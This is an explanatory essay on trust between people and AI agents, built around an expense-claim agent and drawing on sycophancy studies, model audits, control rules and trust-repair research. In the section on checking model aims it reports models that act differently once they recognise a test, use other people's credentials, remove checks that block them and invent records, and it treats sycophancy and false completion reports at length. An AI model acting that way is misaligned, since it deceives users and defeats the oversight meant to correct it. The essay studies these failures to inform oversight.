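In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described manipulating or deceiving somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people considered a personal conflict with the help of a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. In one, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got the sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

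The experiments measured what people intended to do after a short exchange, so they don't show how many friendships suffered. The comparison with people is also imperfect, since strangers who judge a conflict online may be harsher than a good friend would be. But the experiments avoid that problem by comparing two kinds of AI. Their results suggest that sycophancy is hard for the market to correct, because the people it misleads give it good ratings. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, their trust is unwarranted, since it grew as the advice became less useful.

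### Can developers show what a model's aims are?

A buyer might hope the developer has checked the model's aims. OpenAI says researchers can do this by giving the model a fixed set of tests, monitoring what it does in real use, or having other AI agents search for ways to make it misbehave.

Tests are most useful when the model behaves the same way outside them, but capable models often recognise a test. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how a test worked were more likely to respect warnings in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped identify the safer models but were less informative about how often each would misbehave.

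Monitoring real use avoids artificial tasks, but monitors can miss things, and rare failures take a long time to appear. If an agent does something seriously wrong in one job out of 10,000, a company would have to watch about 30,000 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, even with a monitor that always recognised it. Searching for failures is faster. OpenAI's auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and invented replacement records without telling the user. A search can prove that a model sometimes does such things, but if it finds nothing, it may have covered the wrong situations.

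Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses several kinds of evidence to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. It concludes that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known problems is low, and that severe unnoticed problems affecting the models' behaviour in all situations are very unlikely. For problems that appear only in certain situations, Anthropic relies partly on safeguards such as monitoring. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as the possibility that the models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

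In October, the evaluation organisation METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

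The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though the reviewers say it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. If limited ability is the main reason to think a model is safe, that reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

METR was considering catastrophes, which would not include an expense agent flattering its user. In everyday work, an employee can see how the agent handles their own claims, which is better evidence than a developer's general assurance. For example, they can ask it about a dinner they know breaks the rules, once neutrally and once in a way that suggests they hope to claim it. If the answer changes, the agent is responding to their hopes. The employee learns little from this test about what the agent would do with access to the company's bank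 account, which is a reason to withhold that access.

### Whose interests come first?

An agent may know what the employee wants and have no bad habits from training, but still serve someone else's interests. Suppose one hotel is worth $100 to the employee and pays no commission, while a similar one is worth $98 and pays the agent's maker $15. An agent that weighted the commission even a seventh as heavily as the employee's interest would choose the second hotel, and the employee would probably never notice the $2 difference. Commercial bias is hardest to detect when options are nearly equal, because no single choice looks wrong, so a record of good results doesn't rule it out.

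Advertising brought this conflict into general-purpose assistants. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements to show them. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with American users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. That same month, Anthropic announced that its assistant, Claude, would carry no advertising. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping, where an assistant without advertisers would look into possible causes, while one with advertisers would also have a reason to consider whether there was something to sell.

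Labelling advertisements and keeping them separate from an AI's answers matters because people are bad at spotting advertising inside an answer. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use chatbots, some of which inserted personalised product advertisements into their replies. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and rated the replies with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned about the practice, they found it manipulative and intrusive.

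Even if OpenAI keeps its promise about answers, a company that sells advertising benefits when people spend longer with its assistant, which may affect how it trains the model. Subscriptions don't remove such conflicts altogether. A company that charges for the computing an agent uses earns more when the agent uses more than the task needs. The employee can see the bill, though, so this conflict is easier to notice than a slanted recommendation.

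Most partnerships involve more than one person. Ramchurn and colleagues discuss smart houses that share a limited supply of renewable energy, and self-driving cars that compete for space at an intersection. They propose giving each person an agent that learns that person's preferences, keeps them private and deals with other systems on the person's behalf. An electric car owner's agent could learn when the owner usually leaves home and buy electricity at the cheapest suitable times.

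People may then try to gain an advantage by misreporting what they need. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest using game theory to design rules under which people do best by being honest. Suppose two drivers want the same charging slot, which is worth $6 to the first and $4 to the second. The higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. If both bid honestly, the first driver gets the slot for $4. The second could win by bidding $7, but would then pay $6 for something worth $4 to them. As Ramchurn and colleagues note, such rules assume people are rational, but the second driver may bid $7 out of annoyance.

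Agents at work also have an official order of authority. In a draft code of conduct for Microsoft's own models, described in Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the code comes first, then the policies of the operator (the organisation that deploys the model), and then the user's instructions. If the employer deploys the expense agent, the employer's policies outrank the employee's instructions.

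An employer can properly limit what an AI agent does for an employee. If the limit on hotels is $200 a night, the agent can still find the employee the best room within it. An instruction never to mention a meal allowance that the employee is entitled to is different, because the agent would then be working against the person it appears to be helping. The requirement that nobody else's interest may override the user's is therefore too strict. Others may set limits, as long as the user can find out what they are and the agent doesn't pretend to be on the user's side when it isn't.

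### Observing, predicting and directing each other

Two people carrying a sofa downstairs share a goal, but they can still drop the sofa if one of them stops without warning. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argue that designers of robots that work with people should start from interdependence, meaning the ways each party's work depends on the other's. Each party then needs to be able to observe the other's relevant state, predict its actions well enough to plan around them, and direct it when necessary.

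| | What the employee needs | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | To see which receipts the agent has read and which lines it has filled in | To see that the employee has already entered a taxi fare by hand |
| Predict | To know that the agent will hold the claim until they approve it | To know that the employee will be on a plane until six and can't answer |
| Direct | To stop the agent or change its instructions midway | To ask for a missing receipt and get it |

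If the agent can't see the taxi fare the employee entered, it will claim the fare again, even though both want a correct claim. Explanations, statements of confidence and honest reports mostly meet the employee's needs in the first two rows of the table. Johnson and colleagues also argue that giving a machine more autonomy doesn't remove any of the needs in the table. An agent that files claims on its own needs less help with each step, but it is harder to follow and interrupt, so the partnership can get worse as the agent improves.

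Ramchurn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI scheduled a team's work in place of a human leader. When it let team members choose the actions they preferred, the team as a whole could end up with poor choices. The AI didn't understand people's constraints and often couldn't tell them the consequences of their choices. Results were best when a person mediated between the AI and the team, and this arrangement also outperformed an all-human team. The mediator could presumably observe and predict both sides, which neither the AI nor the team members could do.

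### Should a partner defer or push back?

The draft code that Microsoft released for consultation in September 2026 puts people's power to direct AI ahead of nearly everything else. Its overriding objective is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI", according to the news agency WAM's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and stay within the scope people have authorised. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that they may not expand their own goals or hide their reasoning from reviewers, and that they should fail a task rather than break a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train any model. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that a revised version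 will guide development from 2027.

A model's aims are hard to check, which is a good argument for these rules. If METR can't confirm from a developer's detailed report that a model's aims are sound, an employee can't either, and the power to stop the agent protects the employee either way. Microsoft also pointed to recent hacking campaigns by AI agents. An agent that removes a check because it is in the way breaks the rule about failing the task. The rules will leave some tasks unfinished when breaking one would have done no harm.

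Ramchurn and colleagues think that designers may need to make AI "push back and police the humans' flawed behaviours". They describe a security-camera operator who trains a system to recognise intruders. If the operator tends to suspect people of a certain age or skin colour, the system learns to flag them, and its alerts then confirm the operator's suspicions. A perfectly obedient system makes this worse because it accepts every correction from the operator as the truth. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that participants who heard no disagreement became surer that they were right.

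The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an AI can push back in several ways. It can object and then comply, decline to do something itself but leave the person free to do it, or act against the person's decision, for instance by filing a claim after the employee has cancelled it. The rules reported from Microsoft's draft forbid acting against people's decisions, but they don't forbid objections, and they require refusals in some cases. Most of the benefit Ramchurn and colleagues hope for could come from objections, such as a message telling the camera operator that 80% of the people they flagged last month were under 25 and that none of them was an intruder.

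The main disagreement concerns cases where an objection is not enough. Ramchurn and colleagues consider letting machines depart from a plan when circumstances change sharply or a person's input comes too late, and think that people may sometimes have to be subordinate to the machine. For example, a drone that has lost contact with its operator and is flying towards a power line should turn. The operator could authorise this in advance, which would keep the turn within the drone's permitted scope, but that only works for emergencies somebody has foreseen.

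The theory of assistance games gives reasons both for an AI to defer to a person and for it to act on its own judgment. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an AI has a reason to let a person switch it off if it is unsure what the person wants and expects the person to decide well. That reason weakens as the AI becomes surer of itself or the person becomes more prone to error. In the hotel example, if the employee answered wrongly 45% of the time, asking would be worth only $7. An agent that trusted its own estimate would therefore switch the booking without asking, expecting to gain $10.

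But that calculation depends on the agent being right that there is a 75% chance the employee wants to save money. If the true chance is 50%, switching without asking loses $40 on average, while asking even this unreliable employee loses $17. Models are often overconfident, and the agent would be using its own confidence to decide not to consult anyone. For now, this seems to favour Microsoft's side on actions, at least where waiting does little harm. That could change if developers found better ways to check what a model is confident about and what its goals are.

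An agent can also be under human control without obeying whoever is typing. If the employee tells the agent to claim the anniversary dinner as client entertainment, the employer's policy ranks above that instruction, so an agent that follows the draft code would refuse. The employer would see the refusal as obedience, even if the employee saw it as pushback. The agent should tell the employee that it has left the dinner out and which rule it applied, so that the employee can raise it with the finance office.

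## How does trust change as people and AI work together?

When an employee starts using the expense agent, their trust rests on what they have heard and how the agent presents itself. After a few months, it can rest on hundreds of expense claims the agent has handled. People usually rely on an AI more as they gain experience with it, but not always because they know it better.

### From first impressions to experience

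Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, compare people with a formula for combining a first impression with experience. Suppose someone starts out thinking that an AI is right with probability p₀, and holds this view as firmly as if they had already seen S cases. After c correct answers and f wrong ones, they should think it is right with probability

(S × p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f).

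If the employee first expects the agent to get 90% of claims right and then sees it get 14 of 20 right, their estimate should fall. It falls to 77% if their first impression carries as much weight as 10 observed cases, but only to 87% if it carries as much weight as 100. A strong reputation can therefore hide a mediocre record for a long time.

Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each worked through 30 problems in grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each problem, people learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, their estimate didn't change. On average, people changed their estimates about half as much as the formula prescribes, but when they did make a change, it was nearly the full amount. Some may have changed their minds slightly without changing the number.

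People were more likely to revise their figure when the result was further from what they expected. For someone who expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, a failure is four times as far from that expectation as a success. Trust may therefore show little change over a run of successes but a clear change after one failure.

Trust can also change for reasons that have little to do with how reliable the AI is. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give to AI agents and then surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about agents' requests over time. One interviewee stopped caring because the requests all looked alike, and a second became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. A third interviewee, with a deadline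 in three hours, said he would read nothing and simply test the result.

### Growing reliance on a coding agent

The largest study of how reliance grows is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked for permission before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

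The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

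Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. Surveys of developers partly support this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents.

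But developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review their actions less closely. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with how often developers approved seven kinds of action without close review. More autonomy went with less scrutiny in 48 of the 77 pairs and with more scrutiny in none. These are modest correlations between different people's answers, so they can't show how any one developer changed.

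Some of the rise in interruptions may also be the same corrections made in a different way, rather than closer monitoring. A user who approves each step can prevent a mistake by refusing a request, whereas a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Among the company's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

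Convenience could explain much of the rise in automatic approval. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or deadlines rather than trust, and one of their interviewees complained about having to click something every 10 seconds. The product required approval for each action by default, so anyone who disliked the requests had to change the settings, and people had more chances to do so the longer they used it.

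A changing mix of users could also produce the increase without anyone changing their behaviour. For example, say 20 of 100 new users always choose automatic approval and 80 never do. If all 20 are still using the agent after 750 sessions, but only 30 of the 80 are, automatic approval will have risen from 20% to 40%. This is a serious possibility because the analysis included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and they would have needed to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study came out.

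The study shows that experienced users rely on the agent more, but not why. Researchers could learn more by following the same people over time and checking whether they interrupted when the agent was going wrong. The results come from one company's product, where nearly all the work was software, which is easier to test than, say, legal advice. Claude itself classified the tasks and the reasons for interruptions.

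Automatic approval has since become even weaker evidence of trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in a mode where an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. A user who lets the agent run may just have kept the default setting.

### When a clean record lowers vigilance

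Complacency means watching a system less closely than the risk justifies because it has worked well so far. Automation bias means accepting a system's output instead of looking at the evidence. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, who didn't notice their ship drifting off course, probably showed both.

People can become less attentive even within a single working session. Anthropic reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks and didn't know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its automated check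 was better than people. But Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of real requests.

Knowing the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people review an agent's actions closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review.

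Checking an agent less as it becomes more reliable can make sense, since each check finds fewer errors, but it is a mistake when the remaining errors are the expensive ones. In the earlier example, the expense agent gets 5% of claims wrong and the employee checks every claim, so checks and missed errors together cost $6 per claim. Suppose that a year later the agent gets only 0.5% of claims wrong, but these are unusual errors, such as a payment to the wrong account, that cost $2,000 each. If the employee now approves claims at a glance and catches 5% of the errors, the missed errors cost $9.50 per claim. The employee is worse off than before, even though the agent makes a tenth as many errors.

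A clean record also becomes less informative when people stop checking. An employee who compares 60 claims with the card statement and finds no errors has good evidence about the agent. If they approve the next 60 at a glance, they learn only that nobody has complained about those claims yet.

People look more closely when the decision is important. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of its permission requests. Plans involve more matters of taste, so the gap isn't a precise measure of vigilance, but it suggests that an agent should ask fewer, more important questions. For example, the expense agent could add up taxi fares without asking, but require the employee to confirm any change to the bank account that receives the money.

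### Avoiding an AI after seeing it err

People can also react too strongly to errors. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between relying on a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

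The employee would make the same mistake if the agent misread one receipt in forty and they went back to typing the amounts themselves, making two errors in forty. Their own errors may bother them less because they know how each one happened.

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. That fits with the earlier result if people expect a lot from algorithms at first and are then disappointed by their errors. But *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse.

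Part of the explanation may be that some errors are easier to see than others. Participants in the 2015 experiments could compare each forecast with the result, and students in Jones and colleagues' experiments adjusted to a model's record only when they learned the correct answers. An employee who doesn't open the card statement never sees the misread receipt. The alternatives also differ in effort, since choosing a human forecaster took none in the 2015 experiments, whereas giving up the expense agent means an evening of typing.

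In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting the employee correct a misread amount in place may therefore keep them using the agent.

### When an update makes experience out of date

An employee's knowledge of an agent's weak spots applies to one version of it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, point out that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team less accurate by conflicting with what users have learned about the old version.

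Suppose a batch of claims contains 80 printed receipts and 20 handwritten ones. The old version of the expense agent reads every printed receipt correctly and half of the handwritten ones, so it is right 90% of the time. The employee has learned this pattern, so they check every handwritten receipt and none of the printed ones. Then an update makes the agent better at handwriting but slightly worse at print.

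| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Printed receipts read correctly (of 80) | 80 | 76 |
| Handwritten receipts read correctly (of 20) | 10 | 19 |
| Agent's accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Errors the employee finds by checking handwriting | 10 | 1 |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 4 |

The agent makes half as many errors as before, but four now reach the finance office instead of none. The employee may not be able to solve this by learning the new pattern. If the four errors fall at random among the 80 printed receipts, the employee can catch them all only by checking every printed receipt.

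Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *compatibility* with the old version as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. If the new version still reads the ten handwritten receipts the old one could read, its compatibility is 86 ÷ 90, or about 96%. Even with compatibility this high, the harm depends on where the new errors fall. Four new errors among the handwritten receipts would have done no damage, because the employee was checking those. Bansal and colleagues suggest training new versions with an extra penalty for errors the old version didn't make, though this may reduce accuracy.

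Users often can't tell when an AI model has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had 252 people use face recognition to identify people in photographs from the American Civil War. For each of eight searches, the software chose at random between a model from 2017 and one from 2021. The newer model typically returned about 20 possible matches, compared with 378 for the older one, and found more of the correct matches. But when people judged whether the model had changed since their previous search, they were right only 48.9% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where there had been one and in 62% of the cases where there hadn't.

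Eight searches, nearly all with different photographs, gave people little time to learn what was normal. An employee who has used the same agent for a year might notice more changes. But an agent's results vary from run to run, and even the researchers who tested models on impossible engineering problems couldn't tell whether a model had changed between runs. By the time a change becomes obvious, it may be too late. Mohanty and colleagues describe a driver whose Tesla swerved towards the median at high speed after an update to its driving software in 2023.

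Makers can help by announcing updates and saying which kinds of cases have got worse, as well as how much average performance has improved. After an update, the employee can check the agent's first claims in full, as they would a new colleague's, including the parts they normally skip. If one claim in five now contains an error, ten full checks have an 89% chance of finding at least one.

### How AI agents rely on their partners

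The agent also has to decide how much to rely on the employee and on any other agents it works with. If it accepts everything they tell it, it passes on their mistakes, but if it questions everything, it wastes their time.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) used a survival game to measure how trust changes. Four players each know the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes if one of them submits all four answers correctly. A player can pay a coin to check another player's puzzle. A player who submits a wrong answer dies, and if nobody submits anything in a round, one player dies at random. Three of the players were copies of the same language model, and the fourth was a scripted partner whose answers Chen could make right or wrong. Chen took it as a sign of trust when a model checked less than it did with no memory of earlier games.

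| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, reliable partner | Checks per game, partner failed in first game | Share of checks aimed at the partner: no memory → after that failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% → 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% → 28% |
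| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% → 22% |

The four larger models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% when the partner was reliable, and they settled near that level after three good games. After the partner's early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on it, while the two Claude models spread theirs across the team, including players who had never been wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash trusted almost no one and did worst in every condition, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody submitted an answer. That result depends on the game punishing delay, which matters less for tasks that can usually wait a day, such as an expense claim.

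Consecutive failures had more effect than scattered ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later aimed 57% of its checks at a partner that had failed in the first two games, compared with 24% at one that had failed in the first and fifth. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a smaller difference, 53% compared with 37%. Chen suggests that two failures in a row form a coherent picture of an unreliable partner.

Clustering affected whom these two models checked, but the number of checks per game was about the same either way. Timing may matter as much as clustering. When two failures in a row came after three good games, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at the partner, although this average includes the games before the failures. The experiment ran each condition only five or ten times, so small differences between models mean little.

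Chen's measure shows how much a model trusts its partner, but not whether it should. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) addressed this with 324 simulated collaborations. In each, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check it or help the partner. Because Chu and Huang specified every probability and cost, they could calculate the best choice at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of the collaborations, and the other six models did so in 57% to 82%.

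Most of the models made unnecessary checks. In 32 cases where the best first move was not to check, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. More than half of the unnecessary checks would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. The expense agent would make this mistake if it asked the employee to confirm the date of a dinner that company rules exclude on any date.

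Some models also overlooked what they could learn from ordinary work. In 15 cases, a slightly more expensive way of dividing the work was worth choosing because it would show which partner was reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol always chose it, while Claude Sonnet 5 chose it once. Yet when Chu and Huang offered Sonnet similar information as a separate audit in seven of these cases, it bought the audit every time. A model may therefore check its partners often and still be poor at learning whom to trust.

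Neither study included a human partner, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an agent would check an employee's work. The simulated partners followed fixed rules, and Chu and Huang told the models the rules. People get tired, learn from mistakes and react to being checked. Chu and Huang cite research that intrusive oversight can reduce people's effort, so an agent that queries every receipt could make the employee answer less carefully.

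Models may also trust people more readily than they trust other software. Chu and Huang cite work by Sun and colleagues in which language models, like human judges, placed more trust in the same content when it was labeled as human-written. Sycophancy could also make models trust people more. An agent that checks another agent too often might still accept the employee's word too easily.

The finding that models differ widely is the most likely to carry over, and an employer can test for these differences before choosing a model. For example, it could tell each agent that a €48 receipt is for €84, once after an employee has made a run of accurate claims and once after the employee has made a mistake. The agent should catch the discrepancy both times, because opening the receipt takes almost no effort.

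## What repairs trust after an AI fails?

Many people trust an AI as much after it fails as they did before. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 187 people who use language models how hallucinations, meaning false statements that sound plausible, had affected their trust. It hadn't changed for 49%, had fallen slightly for 20% and a lot for 31%. Some of these people probably still trust the models too much, and others may now trust them too little. A good repair would bring both groups' trust to the level the AI deserves after the failure, which may be lower than the level before it.

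### What a failure costs

The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025, mostly among German and Swiss users recruited through the researchers' university, LinkedIn and email. Unchanged trust can be reasonable, because someone who already expects one answer in ten to be false learns little from finding one, and 82% of the respondents knew that models hallucinate. Others may never have noticed a failure, since only 68% were sure they had encountered one. Some people who hadn't known about hallucinations lost trust when the questionnaire showed them an example. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure.

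About 11% said they adjust their trust to the stakes. One trusted a model's information completely when a mistake didn't matter and "70-80%" when it did. The model doesn't become less accurate as the stakes rise, so this person is presumably adjusting how much they check, which is sensible.

People don't lose trust in an AI over a failure they don't notice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people's reliance on the model tended to start high and fell only when they had evidence that it was wrong. A vendor that tells customers about a failure may therefore look worse than a rival whose failures stay hidden, which gives vendors a reason to keep quiet.

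### Errors, choices and dishonesty

A trust violation happens when a partner fails to do what someone trusted it to do. The expense agent violates trust in its ability if it reads €48 as €84. It violates trust in its integrity if it reports checking 40 receipts after opening only 37, and trust in its benevolence if it books a worse hotel because that hotel pays the agent's maker a commission. Esterwood and Robert (2022) noted that research on robots had not explicitly examined violations of benevolence. They suggested what these might look like, such as a robot undermining one teammate to serve another.

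*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared two explanations for a partner's failure. In a simulated military mission, participants followed a virtual human or a robot that warned them of danger. After they met a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining an error repaired participants' view of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a choice repaired only their view of its ability. Whether the partner was a virtual human or a robot made no difference.

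This would make sense if people treat an explained choice as an admission of priorities. The partner knew about the risk, accepted it on the participant's behalf and would presumably do so again. If the expense agent misread a receipt, the employee can still believe that it was trying to get the claim right. But if it filed the claim without approval because the deadline seemed more important, the employee has learned that it puts some goals ahead of the employee's permission.

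Other experiments suggest that some failures damage trust more than others. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), a robot's moral violations reduced people's moral trust and their willingness to work with it again more than its poor performance did. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), people saw three conversations in which a chatbot got the time of a restaurant booking wrong, invented a research article, or gave biased career advice by suggesting nursing and teaching to a woman who liked problem solving. They were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the booking error than after either of the other two.

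This difference can be rational. Suppose careful agents misread 2% of receipts and careless ones misread 5%, and the employee thinks there is a 10% chance that their agent is careless. One misread receipt raises that chance to only about 22%, because careful agents misread receipts too. Now suppose honest agents falsely claim to have done a complete check once in 1,000 claims, and dishonest ones once in five. If the employee starts with a 10% chance that their agent is dishonest, one false claim raises it to about 96%.

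With a language model, the employee may not be able to tell from the report which kind of failure has occurred. The agent may have written "all receipts checked" because it lost track of three files, or because its training rewarded reports that sounded complete. A log of the files the agent opened across many claims could show whether the false statement was a one-time mistake or part of a pattern.

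### What counts as a repair

Trust repair is whatever a partner, or those responsible for it, says or does to restore trust after a violation, such as an expense agent claiming a hotel bill twice. Most research covers four verbal repairs: apologies, explanations, promises and denials. Some researchers also study compensation and announcements that the software has changed.

| Repair | What the employee might receive | What would make it a reason for trust |
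|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I claimed the hotel twice." | The agent found the error without help |
| Explanation | "The bill arrived in two emails and I counted both." | The log shows two emails |
| Promise | "I won't claim a bill twice again." | The software now blocks duplicates |
| Denial | "The hotel charged you twice." | The card statement shows two payments |
| Compensation | A refund of the month's fee | The refund costs the vendor enough to make prevention worthwhile |
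| Update notice | "My software has been updated." | The new version passes tests on claims like this one |

The right-hand column lists facts that the employee can check without relying on the agent's word. *AI Apology* (Harland, 2024) lists twelve components of an apology, including taking responsibility, expressing regret, explaining the cause and offering to repair the damage. In one example, a café server spills coffee on a customer's book while looking at a phone. Eleven of the components are things the server can say or ways of saying them, and the other is to replace the book and put the phone away. A chatbot can produce those eleven with almost no effort, whether or not anyone repairs the damage and changes the behavior that caused it.

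### What the experiments found

*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert that combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants. It compared robots that tried to repair trust with robots that made no attempt. The repairs had a real effect, and apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful."

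Repeated failures make trust harder to repair. In a study described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made several mistakes. After three mistakes, none of the four verbal repair strategies fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness. Robert worried that people might then work around a robot even if it had improved.

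*Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) tested a robot that repeatedly failed by giving mismatched verbal and non-verbal information. People's trust fell more when the robot made a promise and broke it than when it gave a general apology.

Explanations did better in an experiment where the robot had a good reason for its behaviour. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the player called the robot to a fire that needed both of them, and it didn't come for 30 seconds. The player couldn't see that it was helping somebody leave the building. Half the players got the message "I'm busy," and the other half were told that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

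| Average trust (1–10) | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop, but players who received it had regained nearly all their trust by the end. On a longer questionnaire, however, average trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, from 71 to 64 without the explanation and from 72 to 66 with it. With 19 players in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

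This robot had also explained a choice, and people's rating of its integrity rose, whereas Kox and colleagues found that explaining a choice didn't repair integrity. The difference may lie in the priorities the explanations revealed. The partner in Kox and colleagues' study had put speed ahead of the participant's safety, while this robot had put saving a person's life ahead of dealing with a fire. If so, explaining a choice restores trust when people would have made the same choice.

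Chatbots can tailor an apology to the situation, which could make it more effective than a robot's fixed phrase. Ashktorab and colleagues showed 162 people pairs of apologies and asked which they preferred. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry." An explanatory one added the cause of the error, such as a missed time difference, and an empathic one acknowledged the inconvenience or harm. People generally preferred explanations, but they favoured empathy when the chatbot had given biased career advice and had no clear preference when it had invented an article. They were judging a fictional user's conversation, and every version ended with the chatbot correcting the error. The results therefore show which apologies people prefer, but not whether an apology would change how much they rely on the chatbot.

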